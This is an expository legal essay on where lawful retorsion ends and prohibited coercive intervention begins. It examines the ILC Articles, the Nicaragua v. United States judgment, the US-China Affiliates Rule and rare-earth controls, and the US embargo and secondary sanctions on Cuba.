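# Where lawful retorsion ends and prohibited coercive intervention begins

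## Unfriendly acts, countermeasures and the rule against intervention

Retorsion is an unfriendly act by one state toward another that breaks no obligation between them, such as ending an aid programme, refusing visas or recalling an ambassador. States often do these things and do not have to justify them. Under the rule against intervention, however, no state may coerce another over matters the other is free to decide, such as its form of government or its choice of allies. Retorsion is easy to reconcile with this rule when the pressure is light. It is harder to reconcile when a state with a large economy cuts another country off from something it badly needs to get it to change a policy. Each refusal to trade may be lawful on its own, but governments still disagree about whether its purpose can make it unlawful.

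### Retorsion, countermeasures and sanctions

The usual definitions come from the International Law Commission's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* and the commentary on them. The Commission is a body of lawyers whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify and develop international law. Its Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely heavily on them.

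*Countermeasures*, a chapter of the International Law Commission's commentary, defines retorsion mainly to set it aside. It describes retorsion as "unfriendly" conduct that is "not inconsistent with any international obligation" of the state engaging in it. The Commission's examples are limits on diplomatic relations or other contacts, embargoes of various kinds, and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. Retorsion may be a response to another state's wrongful act, but it doesn't have to be.

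A countermeasure is an act that would otherwise breach an obligation, but that the law excuses because it responds to an earlier wrong by the target and seeks to end it. For example, if one state freezes another's assets in breach of an agreement between them, Article 22 can excuse the breach under conditions set out in the later Articles. The target must actually have committed the earlier wrong, and that wrong must have injured the responding state. The response may breach only obligations owed to the wrongdoer. Its purpose must be to make the wrongdoer stop and repair the damage, not to punish it, so the measure should be temporary and as reversible as circumstances permit. It must also be proportionate and not involve force, and the injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate.

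The distinction matters because a state practising retorsion only has to show that it broke no legal obligation, whereas a state relying on a countermeasure needs a prior wrong and an excuse for its own breach, and bears the risk of being mistaken. In a 1978 arbitration between the United States and France over an aviation agreement, the tribunal remarked that each state "establishes for itself its legal situation" toward others, which could be read as letting states judge their own cases. The International Law Commission (2001) rejected that reading in its July 2001 draft of the commentary. The tribunal had gone on to find that the United States was in fact responding to a French breach, and it never held that an unjustified belief in a breach would have been enough.

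Journalists tend to call all of this "sanctions", a word the International Law Commission considers imprecise. People often use it for action by a group of states or under the mandate of an international organisation, while the chapter of the UN Charter on Security Council enforcement uses only the term "measures". Unilateral sanctions are economic measures that a state takes without the Security Council's authority. The term doesn't indicate whether a measure is lawful. An import ban, for example, can be retorsion if no trade agreement prohibits it, a countermeasure if one does and the target has committed a wrong, or simply a breach.

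### The two elements of the non-intervention rule

The International Court of Justice gave the rule its standard form in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. Intervention is wrongful when it meets two conditions: it must use coercion, and the coercion must bear on matters that each state may decide freely.

A state's reserved domain consists of the matters it may decide freely. Kunig (2008), in *Intervention, Prohibition of*, an entry in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law, describes it as everything that treaties, custom and other international rules do not regulate, and observes that it keeps shrinking as states sign more treaties. Read literally, this definition would leave very little, because international law now touches almost every subject. The Court's wording suggests a broader domain that includes any matter on which the law leaves the state a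 choice. Tariffs, for example, are a regulated subject for a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has accepted ceilings on them, but the member's choice of any rate below the ceiling belongs to its reserved domain.

Some very harsh pressure is therefore not intervention. No state is free to wage a war of aggression, so sanctions meant only to stop one do not coerce a state on a matter it is free to decide. The sanctions may still violate a trade agreement or human rights law, and a state that breaches either has to find an excuse within that agreement or law.

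Coercion turns interference into prohibited intervention, but no treaty or judgment defines it. Kunig recounts that the classical approach counted only military force as coercion, which made the ban on intervention the same as the ban on force. After the Second World War, the concept expanded to include economic, political and diplomatic means. State conduct ranges from armed force, which is clearly coercive, to a friendly offer to mediate, which nobody considers coercive. Theories differ on the cases in between, with some based on threats and demands and others on a state's loss of control over its own affairs.

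The most accepted wording of the rule is in the Friendly Relations Declaration, which the General Assembly adopted on October 24, 1970. The text, in the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the Sixth Committee* (1970), denies every state the right to intervene in another's internal or external affairs "for any reason whatever". It also forbids every state to use, or encourage others to use, economic, political or other measures that "coerce another State" in order to make it subordinate its sovereign rights and to gain some advantage from it.

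This sentence names economic measures outright, so nobody can easily maintain that the rule concerns only soldiers and rebels. The words "in order to" also make purpose part of the offence. But the rule covers only measures that "coerce", a verb the drafters left undefined, so a government that imposes an embargo can accept every word of the Declaration and still deny that its embargo coerces anyone. Elsewhere the drafters wrote that states "should" co-operate in science and technology, but used "shall" for firmer duties. Little in the Declaration plainly forbids a country from keeping its technology to itself.

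### How customary law forms

The Declaration is a General Assembly resolution, which does not by itself bind states. Regional treaties such as the Charter of the Organization of American States contain the non-intervention rule, but between most pairs of countries the rule binds as custom. The International Law Commission drew up sixteen conclusions on how to identify custom, which are annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019).

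A customary rule needs both a general practice and *opinio juris*, the belief of the states concerned that law requires or permits what they do, so habit alone is not enough. Practice includes what states do and say, and sometimes their failure to act. It must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be old. Evidence of *opinio juris* can come from official statements, government legal opinions and diplomatic letters. It can also come from silence, if the state could have protested and the circumstances called for it. Under Conclusion 12, a resolution cannot create custom by itself, but it can be evidence of what states accept as law. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming is not bound by it for as long as it keeps objecting, unless the rule is one of the few from which no state may depart.

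The General Assembly adopted the 1970 Declaration by consensus, as a restatement of existing law, and it carries great weight. In 1981 the Assembly passed a broader declaration against intervention, but Kunig dismisses it as evidence of custom because many states opposed it. States are also divided over economic pressure. For decades, a good number of governments have imposed sanctions and insisted on their right to do so, which supplies both practice and *opinio juris* against a ban. That is a strong reason to doubt that custom specifically bans economic pressure, but a weaker reason to conclude that such pressure can never amount to coercion under the general rule against intervention, which everyone accepts.

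### Whether purpose can make a lawful act unlawful

In 2001 the Commission put acts of retorsion outside its Articles "whatever their motivation", provided they are compatible with the acting state's obligations toward the target. The duty not to intervene is one of those obligations, so an aid cut is retorsion provided it is not intervention. The Articles therefore do not settle whether a particular aid cut is retorsion or intervention.

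The idea that purpose could matter is at least coherent, because criminal law sometimes works that way. A man may lawfully report his neighbour's tax fraud or ask his neighbour for money, but in many countries he commits blackmail if he offers to keep quiet in return for the money. The analogy is limited because legislatures have defined blackmail, but no one has defined an equivalent for states, and governments routinely link favours to demands.

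Kunig takes a middle position. He argues that motive is relevant but cannot be the only test, because economies are so entangled that almost any economic act puts somebody under pressure. He also considers the intensity of the measure, the result it actually reached, and the relationship between means and object, but does not say how to weigh these factors against each other. He is firmer that merely ending aid to a developing country is not intervention, and neither is merely breaching an economic treaty. He treats embargoes as borderline, although the Commission had listed them among its examples of retorsion seven years earlier.

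### The Affiliates Rule and the rare-earth controls

A recent exchange between the United States and China shows how hard the labels are to apply. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that may not receive controlled American goods or technology without a licence. In late September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. According to the suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025), the rule automatically extended these restrictions to any entity at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities. It would cover, for example, a company in which two listed firms held 30 and 20 percent.

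On October 9 China announced export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and on related equipment and battery materials. One of the announcements, No. 61, applied outside China and had its own affiliates rule, which Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) describes as similar in effect to the American one. The timing suggests a reply, but the controls may not have been only that. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), dates the first Chinese controls on rare earths to April 2025, months before the Affiliates Rule, and treats the October controls as an expansion.

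The US Treasury Secretary then announced the suspension of the Affiliates Rule in a television interview on October 30, and a White House fact sheet followed on November 1, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird* (2025). China agreed to suspend its October controls in exchange, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) points out that the American suspension also freed the affiliates of listed companies from countries other than China.

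The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had set the rule to return automatically on November 10, 2026, but on November 9 it published a notice extending the suspension until January 10, 2027. The notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), gives no reason and does not mention China. On the same day, China extended its own pause to January 10 and suspended its export controls on 16 American entities for two more months. Its commerce ministry tied the suspension for the 16 entities to the eighth round of trade talks between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen ten days later, but Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls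 remained.

Whether any of this was retorsion depends on treaty obligations, because custom puts no general duty on a state to sell its goods. Both countries belong to the WTO. Its agreement on trade in goods, the GATT, bars most export restrictions in Article XI, but Article XXI allows a member to take action it considers necessary for its essential security in certain listed circumstances. No ruling has settled whether Article XXI covers the Affiliates Rule. If it does, the United States did not breach the GATT and the rule looks like retorsion. Otherwise, the rule was a breach, and it would be hard to defend as a countermeasure because BIS's suspension notices cite American statutes and security interests and identify no wrongful act by China.

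The same two articles apply to China's October controls. Reuters calls the controls "trade countermeasures" in the ordinary newspaper sense. They would be countermeasures in the legal sense only if the United States had first breached international law, and it is uncertain whether the Affiliates Rule did so. Announcement No. 61 also reached companies in third countries, and a countermeasure does not excuse breaching an obligation owed to a state that did no wrong.

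The WTO also has its own procedure for authorising retaliation, which the International Law Commission gives as an example of a special regime that can displace the general law of countermeasures. In a 2005 WTO case, Mexico defended a tax on soft drinks as a way to make the United States comply with the North American trade agreement. The European Communities, as a third party, raised the "difficult question" of whether countermeasures can excuse a breach of WTO law. The panel rejected Mexico's defence on the narrower ground that the GATT exception Mexico invoked concerns enforcement within a state, not between states.

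The November suspensions are easy to justify legally, since a state that lifts its own restriction ordinarily breaks no obligation. They also show why the line between retorsion and intervention is hard to draw. The United States is free to decide which foreign firms may buy its technology, within the limits of its treaties, and China has the same freedom over its minerals. Each government used its restrictions to influence a choice the other was free to make, and each then made concessions. If an improper purpose were enough to turn retorsion into intervention, both could be accused of intervention, along with most governments that have ever bargained over trade.

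Kunig's other factors favour leniency here. The two economies are closely matched, and BIS estimated that a year without the Affiliates Rule would avoid only 245 licence applications, although that figure excludes sales that suppliers would never have attempted under the rule. The same bargain between a great power and a country with no rare earths to withhold would be harder to accept, even if each measure were lawful on its own.

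## The trade embargo in Nicaragua v. United States

The International Court of Justice gave the non-intervention rule its standard form in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). Nicaragua argued that the United States had intervened in its affairs through economic pressure, by ending aid, cutting imports of Nicaraguan sugar and finally banning all trade. The Court rejected this argument in a single sentence, without giving reasons. But it held that the trade ban was unlawful because it broke a commercial treaty between the two countries.

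### Aid, sugar and the embargo

The Sandinistas, a left-wing revolutionary movement, took power in Nicaragua in July 1979 after the fall of President Anastasio Somoza. The United States was friendly at first and provided more than $100 million in economic aid by January 1981. Before paying out the aid, Congress required the president to certify that Nicaragua was not supporting violence or terrorism in other countries, which President Carter did in September 1980. The United States then received reports that Nicaragua was helping to arm guerrillas in El Salvador. It suspended the aid in January 1981 and ended it on April 1. Nicaragua's finance minister put the cost at more than $36 million a year.

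The United States next cut Nicaragua's sugar import quota by 90 percent, a loss that the minister valued at $15 million to $18 million because Nicaraguan sugar fetched preferential prices on the American market. The judgment dates this cut to September 23, 1983 in paragraphs 124 and 276, but to April 1981 in paragraph 244. *International Economic Law* (Hofmann, Kokott and colleagues, 1993), a chapter of a printed digest of the Court's decisions, also gives the 1981 date, so it isn't a scanning error in online copies. It is probably a slip, because paragraph 124 ties the cut to a presidential proclamation of September 1983, and April 1981 is the date of the aid cut, which paragraph 244 mentions just before the sugar. If the 1983 date is right, the pressure grew in steps over four years.

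On May 1, 1985, President Reagan declared a national emergency and banned all imports from Nicaragua and exports to it. He also closed American ports to Nicaraguan ships and stopped Nicaraguan aircraft from flying to or from the United States. Judge Robert Jennings noted in his dissent that the ban exempted exports to the "organized democratic resistance" (International Court of Justice, 1986). This meant the contras, the armed groups fighting the Sandinistas. The United States had been funding, training and arming the contras, and had also mined Nicaraguan ports and attacked oil installations. Nicaragua also accused the United States of blocking loans at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank.

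Nicaragua brought its case in April 1984, a year before the embargo. The United States disputed the Court's jurisdiction, but the Court ruled against it in November, and it withdrew from the case in January 1985. Nicaragua's main written argument was due on April 30, 1985, the day before the embargo, so its lawyers had to address the embargo later. The United States did not attend the hearings that September, so the Court decided the economic claim without any American argument on it.

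### What the Court counted as intervention

The Court could not apply the treaties on which Nicaragua had mainly relied. When the United States accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1946, it excluded disputes under multilateral treaties unless every treaty party affected by the decision was also a party to the case. This reservation ruled out the UN Charter and the Charter of the Organization of American States (OAS), which has an article specifically against economic and political coercion. The Court could apply only customary law and one bilateral treaty.

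In paragraph 205, the International Court of Justice set out the two elements of the customary rule against intervention, but said it would define only the aspects relevant to this dispute. The first element is that the intervention concerns matters a state may decide freely, such as its political, economic, social and cultural system and its foreign policy. The second is coercion, which the Court called "particularly obvious" where a state uses force, either directly or by supporting armed groups in another country. The Court said it was primarily concerned with interventions of this kind. It did not say that force was the only form of coercion, but it described no other.

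The Court then checked the rule against state practice. It asked whether governments had come to believe in a general right to help the opposition in another country, and found that none had claimed such a legal right. It did not similarly survey state practice on embargoes or aid cuts.

US support for the contras was the easy part of the case. The Court found that the United States had supported them to coerce Nicaragua on matters Nicaragua was free to decide, and that the contras wanted to overthrow the government. It did not need to decide whether the United States shared that aim, because helping armed bands to coerce their government was enough to break the non-intervention rule. The Court held by twelve votes to three that the United States had broken it.

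The Court's treatment of funding is more relevant to economic pressure than its treatment of arms and training. It held that arming and training the contras involved force, and that merely funding them did not but was still "undoubtedly an act of intervention". A state can therefore breach the rule against intervention by providing money alone, although here the money supported an armed rebellion, so the coercion was still violent. The Court was strict even about humanitarian aid, which Congress had substituted for military aid from October 1984. Such aid would escape condemnation as intervention only if the United States gave it to everyone in need in Nicaragua, and not just to the contras and their dependants. The Court did not apply the same strictness to what the United States withheld from the Nicaraguan government.

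### A "systematic violation" and a one-sentence answer

Nicaragua described the economic measures as an "indirect" form of intervention. Its lawyers conceded that some of the measures were not unlawful in themselves, but argued that the measures added up to "a systematic violation of the principle of non-intervention".

Individually, the measures look like ordinary choices. A donor may stop giving, and a country may decide whose sugar it buys. The cumulative argument depends on a pattern of repeated steps by one government against the same country for the same end. Nicaragua alleged that the United States aimed to damage its economy and weaken its political system until it accepted American policies and demands. There was some evidence of such a purpose. In April 1985 President Reagan reported to Congress that American policy had "consistently sought to achieve changes in Nicaraguan government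 policy and behavior", although he denied trying to overthrow the government. Much of what he wanted to change, including Nicaragua's alliances and its form of government, lay within Nicaragua's reserved domain. The open question was whether the economic pressure amounted to coercion.

In paragraph 245 of its judgment, the International Court of Justice held that "such action on the economic plane as is here complained of" did not breach the customary rule of non-intervention. It did not consider possible breaches of the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, because they appeared to be outside its jurisdiction and Nicaragua had not formally complained of them. It left the question of the bilateral treaty for later.

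That is the whole ruling. The Court had recorded the finance minister's figures but did not weigh them, and it did not discuss whether lawful acts can become unlawful in combination. Nicaragua had argued the measures together, so "such action" most naturally covers them together. On that reading, the Court did reject the cumulative claim on these facts. It is unclear how many judges agreed, because none of the sixteen numbered decisions they voted on at the end of the judgment decides the claim that economic pressure was intervention.

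### Why the embargo was unlawful all the same

The two countries had signed a Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation in 1956. It was bilateral, so the American exclusion did not apply to it, and it allowed either side to bring disputes about it to the Court. Nicaragua claimed that the United States had broken Article XIX, which guaranteed freedom of commerce and navigation between them, and that it had defeated the treaty's "object and purpose", which would be a breach of customary law.

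Nicaragua argued that the purpose of a treaty of friendship obliges each party to behave amicably toward the other. If the Court had accepted this, every act of retorsion between the two countries would have been illegal, since retorsion is unfriendly by definition. The Court rejected the argument. It held that the treaty's purpose was friendship in the specific fields the treaty covered, and that an unfriendly act outside those fields did not defeat that purpose.

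In paragraph 276 the Court stated the general position on trade. A state need not continue "particular trade relations longer than it sees fit to do so", unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it. The 1956 treaty was such a commitment, and the Court tested the measures against it one by one:

- The embargo abruptly ended all commerce between the parties, which will normally defeat the purpose of a commercial treaty.
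- The sugar cut did not go so far. The Court did not elaborate, but the cut reduced trade in one product and left the rest alone.
- Aid is voluntary, so ending it could defeat the treaty's purpose only in exceptional circumstances. Nicaragua must also have known that the American statute made the aid conditional on its conduct.
- The opposition to bank loans had too little connection with the treaty.

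The Court judged each act against the treaty's obligations and gave little weight to the damage to Nicaragua. The minister estimated that Nicaragua lost at least twice as much from the aid as from the sugar, yet the Court treated the aid as something the United States could withdraw almost at will.

The case under Article XIX was simpler. The article gave each country's ships the right to enter the other's ports. The treaty required a year's notice to end it, but the United States gave notice on the same day that it declared the embargo, so Nicaraguan ships kept their right in the meantime. *The Nicaraguan Military Activities Case (Nicaragua v. United States of America)*, an article by Almond, a professor at the US National Defense University, gives the treaty's end date as May 1, 1986, which was eight weeks before the judgment. On the Court's reasoning, the United States could have given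 notice, waited a year and then imposed the same embargo, with the same loss of trade for Nicaragua, without breaking this treaty. The embargo would then have been retorsion, provided that no other obligation, such as one under the GATT, forbade it.

The Court found both breaches by twelve votes to three. Each vote also covered the American attacks on Nicaraguan territory, so the numbers don't measure support for the embargo finding alone.

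The finding about object and purpose has drawn the most criticism. Judge Shigeru Oda (1986), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Oda*, objected that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties uses the phrase to judge reservations, modifications and breaches of particular provisions, and does not make undermining a treaty's purpose a breach by itself. His list omitted Article 18 of the Convention, mentioned by Almond, which applies the phrase to states that have signed a treaty. But that article covers the period before a treaty enters into force, so it gives the majority little support. Jennings argued that a treaty cannot have a purpose independent of its terms, and Almond complained that the phrase is vague and invites subjective judgments. These are fair objections to a broad doctrine, but they make little difference to the embargo, which on the Court's reading had also broken a specific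 treaty article.

### The security exception

The United States still had a possible defence. Article XXI of the treaty allowed measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests", and President Reagan had declared Nicaragua's policies an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American security.

The International Court of Justice compared the security clause in the 1956 treaty with the one in the GATT, which permits action that a state "considers necessary". The 1956 treaty used only the word "necessary", so the Court inferred that a party could not be the sole judge of necessity. The Court would ask whether the risk to security was reasonable and whether the measure was necessary rather than merely useful. It found no evidence of how Nicaragua's policies had become a threat to essential security interests by May 1985, when the United States imposed the embargo. Those policies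 had been the same for four years, and the United States had criticised them throughout.

One objection to this reasoning is that if a government spends four years on milder measures, a court may treat the delay as a sign that there was never much of a threat. But the government invoking an exception is best placed to explain what changed, and the United States left the case before the stage at which it could have done so. Both Oda and Jennings noted that it had not cited Article XXI when it announced the embargo. The defence failed largely for lack of evidence, so a better-documented embargo might pass the same test.

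### Three readings of the unexplained sentence

Governments that impose sanctions would like paragraph 245 to mean that economic pressure is never intervention. This reading has some support. The United States, a very large economy, had closed its market to Nicaragua, a small, poor neighbour, with the avowed aim of changing Nicaragua's policies, while also funding a rebellion against it. If such severe measures were not coercive, it is hard to think of peacetime economic measures that would be. The Court also affirmed the freedom to end trade in broad terms a few pages later.

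The phrase "as is here complained of" confines the Court's ruling to the acts in Nicaragua's complaint. It would have been unnecessary if the Court had meant that economic measures can never be intervention. A blanket exemption would also be hard to reconcile with the Friendly Relations Declaration, which names economic measures among the forbidden means of coercion and which the same judgment treats as evidence of customary law.

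The Court's wording better fits a narrower ruling that these particular measures fell short of coercion. Kunig took roughly this position in 2008, when he called embargoes borderline and did not count the mere ending of aid as intervention. A lawyer can argue that a new measure is milder or harsher than those the Court considered in 1986, but the Court never explained how severe a measure must be to count as coercion. The lack of a threshold became an acute problem with the measures against Qatar in 2017.

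The facts of the case suggest that the ruling is weak authority for pressure that works by stopping third countries from dealing with the target. As the Court described them, the aid cut, the sugar quota cut and the embargo withheld the United States' own money, market and ports, but did not forbid companies in other countries to trade with Nicaragua. The alleged blocking of bank loans came closest to cutting Nicaragua off from others' help. Nicaragua included it in its complaint, but the Court left it out when it listed the measures in paragraph 244.

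A firmer inference is that an economic measure does not become coercive just because it is illegal, since the embargo broke a treaty and still did not count as intervention. For retorsion, the important question is whether a measure that breaks no other rule can be coercive. The Court answered no for the measures Nicaragua complained of, but it limited its finding to those measures and left open whether others could be coercive.

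The remaining possibility is that the Court was avoiding a subject on which states disagreed. Western governments were using sanctions and defending their right to do so, while many developing countries wanted economic coercion outlawed. The Court's brief treatment of the issue suggests avoidance, since it examined no practice on economic pressure and wrote that it had "merely to say" that it saw no breach. It also had the treaty as a safer ground for condemning the embargo. Later state practice, especially over Cuba, has not settled the disagreement.

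The sentence is still a ruling, although avoidance may well explain why it is so short. When the International Court of Justice wanted to leave a question open, it said so, as when it declined to determine how a victim of intervention may directly respond. Here it rejected Nicaragua's claim. The judges probably reached a narrow result on these measures and kept quiet about their reasons because a fuller explanation would have been hard to agree on. A government can cite the result with some confidence when it cuts its own aid and trade, but it would need other authority for anything much harsher.

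### The dissents and the end of the case

None of the three dissenting judges examined economic pressure as a form of intervention. Oda thought the Court should not decide the claims under customary law and declined to comment on the doctrine. In discussing the treaty, however, he wrote that trade "is not a duty of a State under general international law" and becomes one only by treaty. This is close to what the majority held in paragraph 276, but unlike the majority, he thought Article XXI could justify the embargo. Jennings agreed that the embargo appeared to breach Article XIX, but saw "no difficulty" in bringing it within the security exception. He considered it obvious that the United States had intervened in Nicaragua, though he did not mention the economic measures. He voted against the majority because he believed the Court had no jurisdiction to decide whether self-defence justified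 the intervention.

Judge Stephen Schwebel (1986), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*, was the only one of the three to answer the intervention claim on its merits. He conceded that the claim looked very strong at first, given the sweeping prohibitions in the OAS Charter and the much more limited rules of customary law. But the Sandinistas had promised the OAS and its members in 1979 that they would hold free elections, respect human rights and stay non-aligned. Schwebel argued that these promises were binding, so Nicaragua was no longer free to decide those matters, and pressing it to keep its word was not intervention. He also argued that the United States was acting in collective self-defence with El Salvador, which he considered decisive.

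The majority rejected both points. It found that the promises were political, not legal undertakings, and that even a binding promise would have been for the OAS to enforce. The disagreement matters beyond this case because a sanctioning state can often find some earlier pledge by its target, and if that pledge is binding, a demand to honour it falls outside the reserved domain. Schwebel was writing mainly about force, though, and his defence fits the economic measures only loosely. He relied on Article 22 of the OAS Charter, which exempts certain peace and security measures from Articles 18 and 20 but does not mention Article 19, which covers economic coercion.

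The Court ordered the United States to stop its unlawful acts and pay reparation. Fourteen judges supported reparation for the treaty breaches, including Oda and Jennings, since both accepted that mining the ports had broken the treaty. The Court rejected Nicaragua's request for an immediate $370.2 million and left the amount to a later stage. Nicaragua dropped the case in September 1991, after the Sandinistas had lost an election, and the Court removed it from its list without ruling on the amount or calculating what the embargo had cost.

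## The US embargo on Cuba and the dispute over unilateral sanctions

The United States has restricted trade with Cuba for more than six decades and openly wants a change of government there. It also penalises foreign companies that do business in Cuba, a kind of pressure the Nicaragua judgment of 1986 did not address. The UN General Assembly calls for an end to the embargo every year, until recently by near-unanimous votes. Governments disagree about whether unilateral sanctions are legal, and the arguments on both sides are weaker than they first look. Many governments treat votes like these as proof that such sanctions are illegal, while others answer that states have imposed them for generations in the belief that they were lawful.

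### The embargo and its aim

The United States imposed its first restriction, a ban on arms sales, in March 1958, while the dictator Fulgencio Batista still ruled, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian. Fidel Castro's revolutionaries overthrew him the following January. In October 1960, after Cuba nationalised American-owned oil refineries without compensation, the United States banned exports to the island except food and medicine. Within two years the embargo covered almost all exports.

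The dispute over property helps explain how the embargo began, but the Helms-Burton Act of 1996 sets political conditions for lifting it. Cuba must legalise political activity, free its political prisoners and commit to free elections, and its transitional government may not include Fidel or Raúl Castro. US officials still describe the aim in similar terms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's 'Maximum Pressure' Campaign on Cuba, Explained* (2026) reports that they want political and economic liberalisation, possibly including the removal of President Miguel Díaz-Canel. In September 2026 the State Department promised to use "every available sanctioning tool" to drive change in Cuba, according to *U.S. Vows to Utilize Every Available Means to Pressure Cuban Regime* (Fernandez, 2026).

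Much of what Washington wants to change, starting with the political system, falls within Cuba's reserved domain, but some of it doesn't. A demand to stop torturing prisoners, for instance, falls outside that domain because no state is free to torture them.

The United States could try to defend the embargo as a countermeasure. It regards Cuba's seizures of American property in the 1960s as unlawful, and an American commission has certified almost 6,000 claims for the losses. But Washington would not lift the embargo in return for compensation alone, so it is seeking more than a countermeasure may be used to obtain. Its better defence is that the embargo is retorsion, because it has no general duty to trade with Cuba.

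### Pressure on foreign companies and governments

That defence covers a country's own trade. Congress went further in 1992, when it barred the foreign subsidiaries of American companies from trading with Cuba. The Helms-Burton Act then extended the sanctions to companies with no American parent. Title III lets US nationals sue anyone who "traffics" in property that Cuba confiscated from them, which can include a foreign hotel chain that runs a resort on the land. Title IV denies visas to executives of such companies and their families. Successive presidents suspended the right to sue until President Trump let it take effect in 2019.

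In January 2025 Trump put Cuba back on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, days after President Biden moved to take it off, and his administration restored a list of Cuban entities with which Americans may not deal. Much harsher measures followed in 2026. On January 29 Trump declared a national emergency over Cuba. His order, *Addressing Threats to the United States by the Government of Cuba* (Federal Register, 2026), allowed an extra tariff on the goods of any country that sold or gave Cuba oil, even through intermediaries. The demand it made about other states' foreign policy was unusually plain for a sanctions text, since the president could relax the order if Cuba, or another affected country, took significant steps to "align sufficiently with the United States on national security and foreign policy matters".

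Nobody ever paid the tariff. White & Case's *United States terminates IEEPA-based tariffs following supreme court decision* (2026) notes that none was in effect when the Supreme Court ruled in February against tariffs under the emergency-powers statute. The emergency remained, and on May 1 Trump used it to issue a second order, the White House's *Imposing Sanctions on Those Responsible for Repression in Cuba* (2026). It allows the government to freeze the American assets of any foreign person who operates, or has ever operated, in Cuba's energy, mining, financial, defence or security sectors. A foreign bank that handles a significant transaction for someone blacklisted under the order can lose its correspondent accounts, which it holds at American banks to make dollar payments. Mayer Brown's *United States Targets Dealings of Foreign Companies and Financial Institutions with Cuba* (2026)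 describes this as an expansion of sanctions beyond the older embargo, which remains in force.

The Treasury added banking, financial and travel restrictions in September, according to *U.S. Intensifies Sanctions on Cuba* (Marquez, 2026). On November 5, the U.S. Treasury Department's *Determination Pursuant to Section 2(a)(i)(A) of Executive Order 14404* (2026) extended the May order to electronics, manufacturing, shipping and technology. The Treasury also listed five Cuban-flagged vessels as blocked property, according to *U.S. Targets Cuba's Oil Tanker Fleet in New Sanctions Crackdown* (Schuler, 2026).

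Some of the pressure is no longer purely economic. CBS News reported in *U.S. intercepts $3 million worth of fuel shipments to Cuba* (2026) that the United States had intercepted 90 shipments of biodiesel. Cuba's foreign minister, Bruno Rodríguez, has accused American naval vessels of harassing oil tankers and called the fuel siege equivalent to a naval blockade. American law allows customs officers to stop cargo in an American port, but stopping a foreign ship on the high seas raises questions about freedom of navigation and the use of force that a right to refuse trade does not resolve.

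### Secondary sanctions as a legal problem

Primary sanctions forbid a state's own people and companies to deal with the target, while secondary sanctions penalise foreigners for doing so. The legal difficulty with secondary sanctions is jurisdiction. A state may normally regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals do abroad, and in narrower cases it may regulate foreign conduct that seriously affects it. A Spanish company's contract with a Cuban ministry does not clearly fall into any of these categories.

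Defenders of the May order can reply that it does not require the Spanish company to do anything. The United States freezes property on its own soil, closes accounts at its own banks and refuses visas at its own border. On this view, a secondary sanction is another refusal to deal, and the company may choose between the Cuban and American markets.

This argument works well for visas and less well for assets already in the United States, which an investment treaty may protect. It hardly works at all for Title III, which applies American law to conduct abroad by letting American courts order foreign companies to pay damages for what they did in Cuba. Few international banks can survive without access to dollars, so they have little real choice. That dependence helps to show coercion, but it does not determine which state has jurisdiction.

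The January tariff order raised the problem in another form because it was aimed at governments. Each country is free to decide whether to sell oil to Cuba. A country that faced the tariff could therefore have claimed, separately from Cuba, that the United States was intervening in its affairs, though it would have had to show that the threat was severe enough to coerce it. If it belonged to the World Trade Organization, it could also have argued that a special tariff on its goods broke trade law.

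Rodríguez centred Cuba's case on the embargo's effects outside the United States when the Assembly held an extra debate in July 2026. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Necessity of ending the economic, commercial and financial embargo* (2026), he predicted that the Americans would claim merely to be exercising a right not to trade, and called that a fallacy. He put the damage at $8.83 billion in the year to February 2026 and attributed it mainly to the measures with effects abroad. In the EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), the European Union's ambassador told the Assembly that the extraterritorial measures "violate commonly accepted rules of international trade", and that EU law forbids member states to implement Helms-Burton. The ambassador acknowledged that the embargo harms Cubans, but did not call the American refusal to trade illegal.

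### How states voted, and why

The 2024 figures come from Raynaldo's *UN Votes Overwhelmingly To End Decades Old US Embargo on CUBA* (2025), and the others from Global Issues' *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low* (2026).

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 59 | 3 | 71 |
| 2024 | 187 | 2 | 1 |
| 2025 | 165 | 7 | 12 |
| 2026 | 130 | 17 | 25 |

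Support for the resolution peaked at 191 votes during the thaw under President Obama, and the United States itself abstained in 2016. In 2024, only Israel joined the United States in voting against it. In 2025, Argentina, Hungary, Paraguay, North Macedonia and Ukraine also voted against it, and twelve states abstained, half of them EU members. Réseau Multipol (2025) notes that the EU had not split like this since 1999. *Resolution Against U.S. Embargo on Cuba Faces Waning Support at UN* (Gomez, 2026) reports that 17 states voted against the resolution on October 28, 2026, including Austria, Barbados, and Bosnia and Herzegovina.

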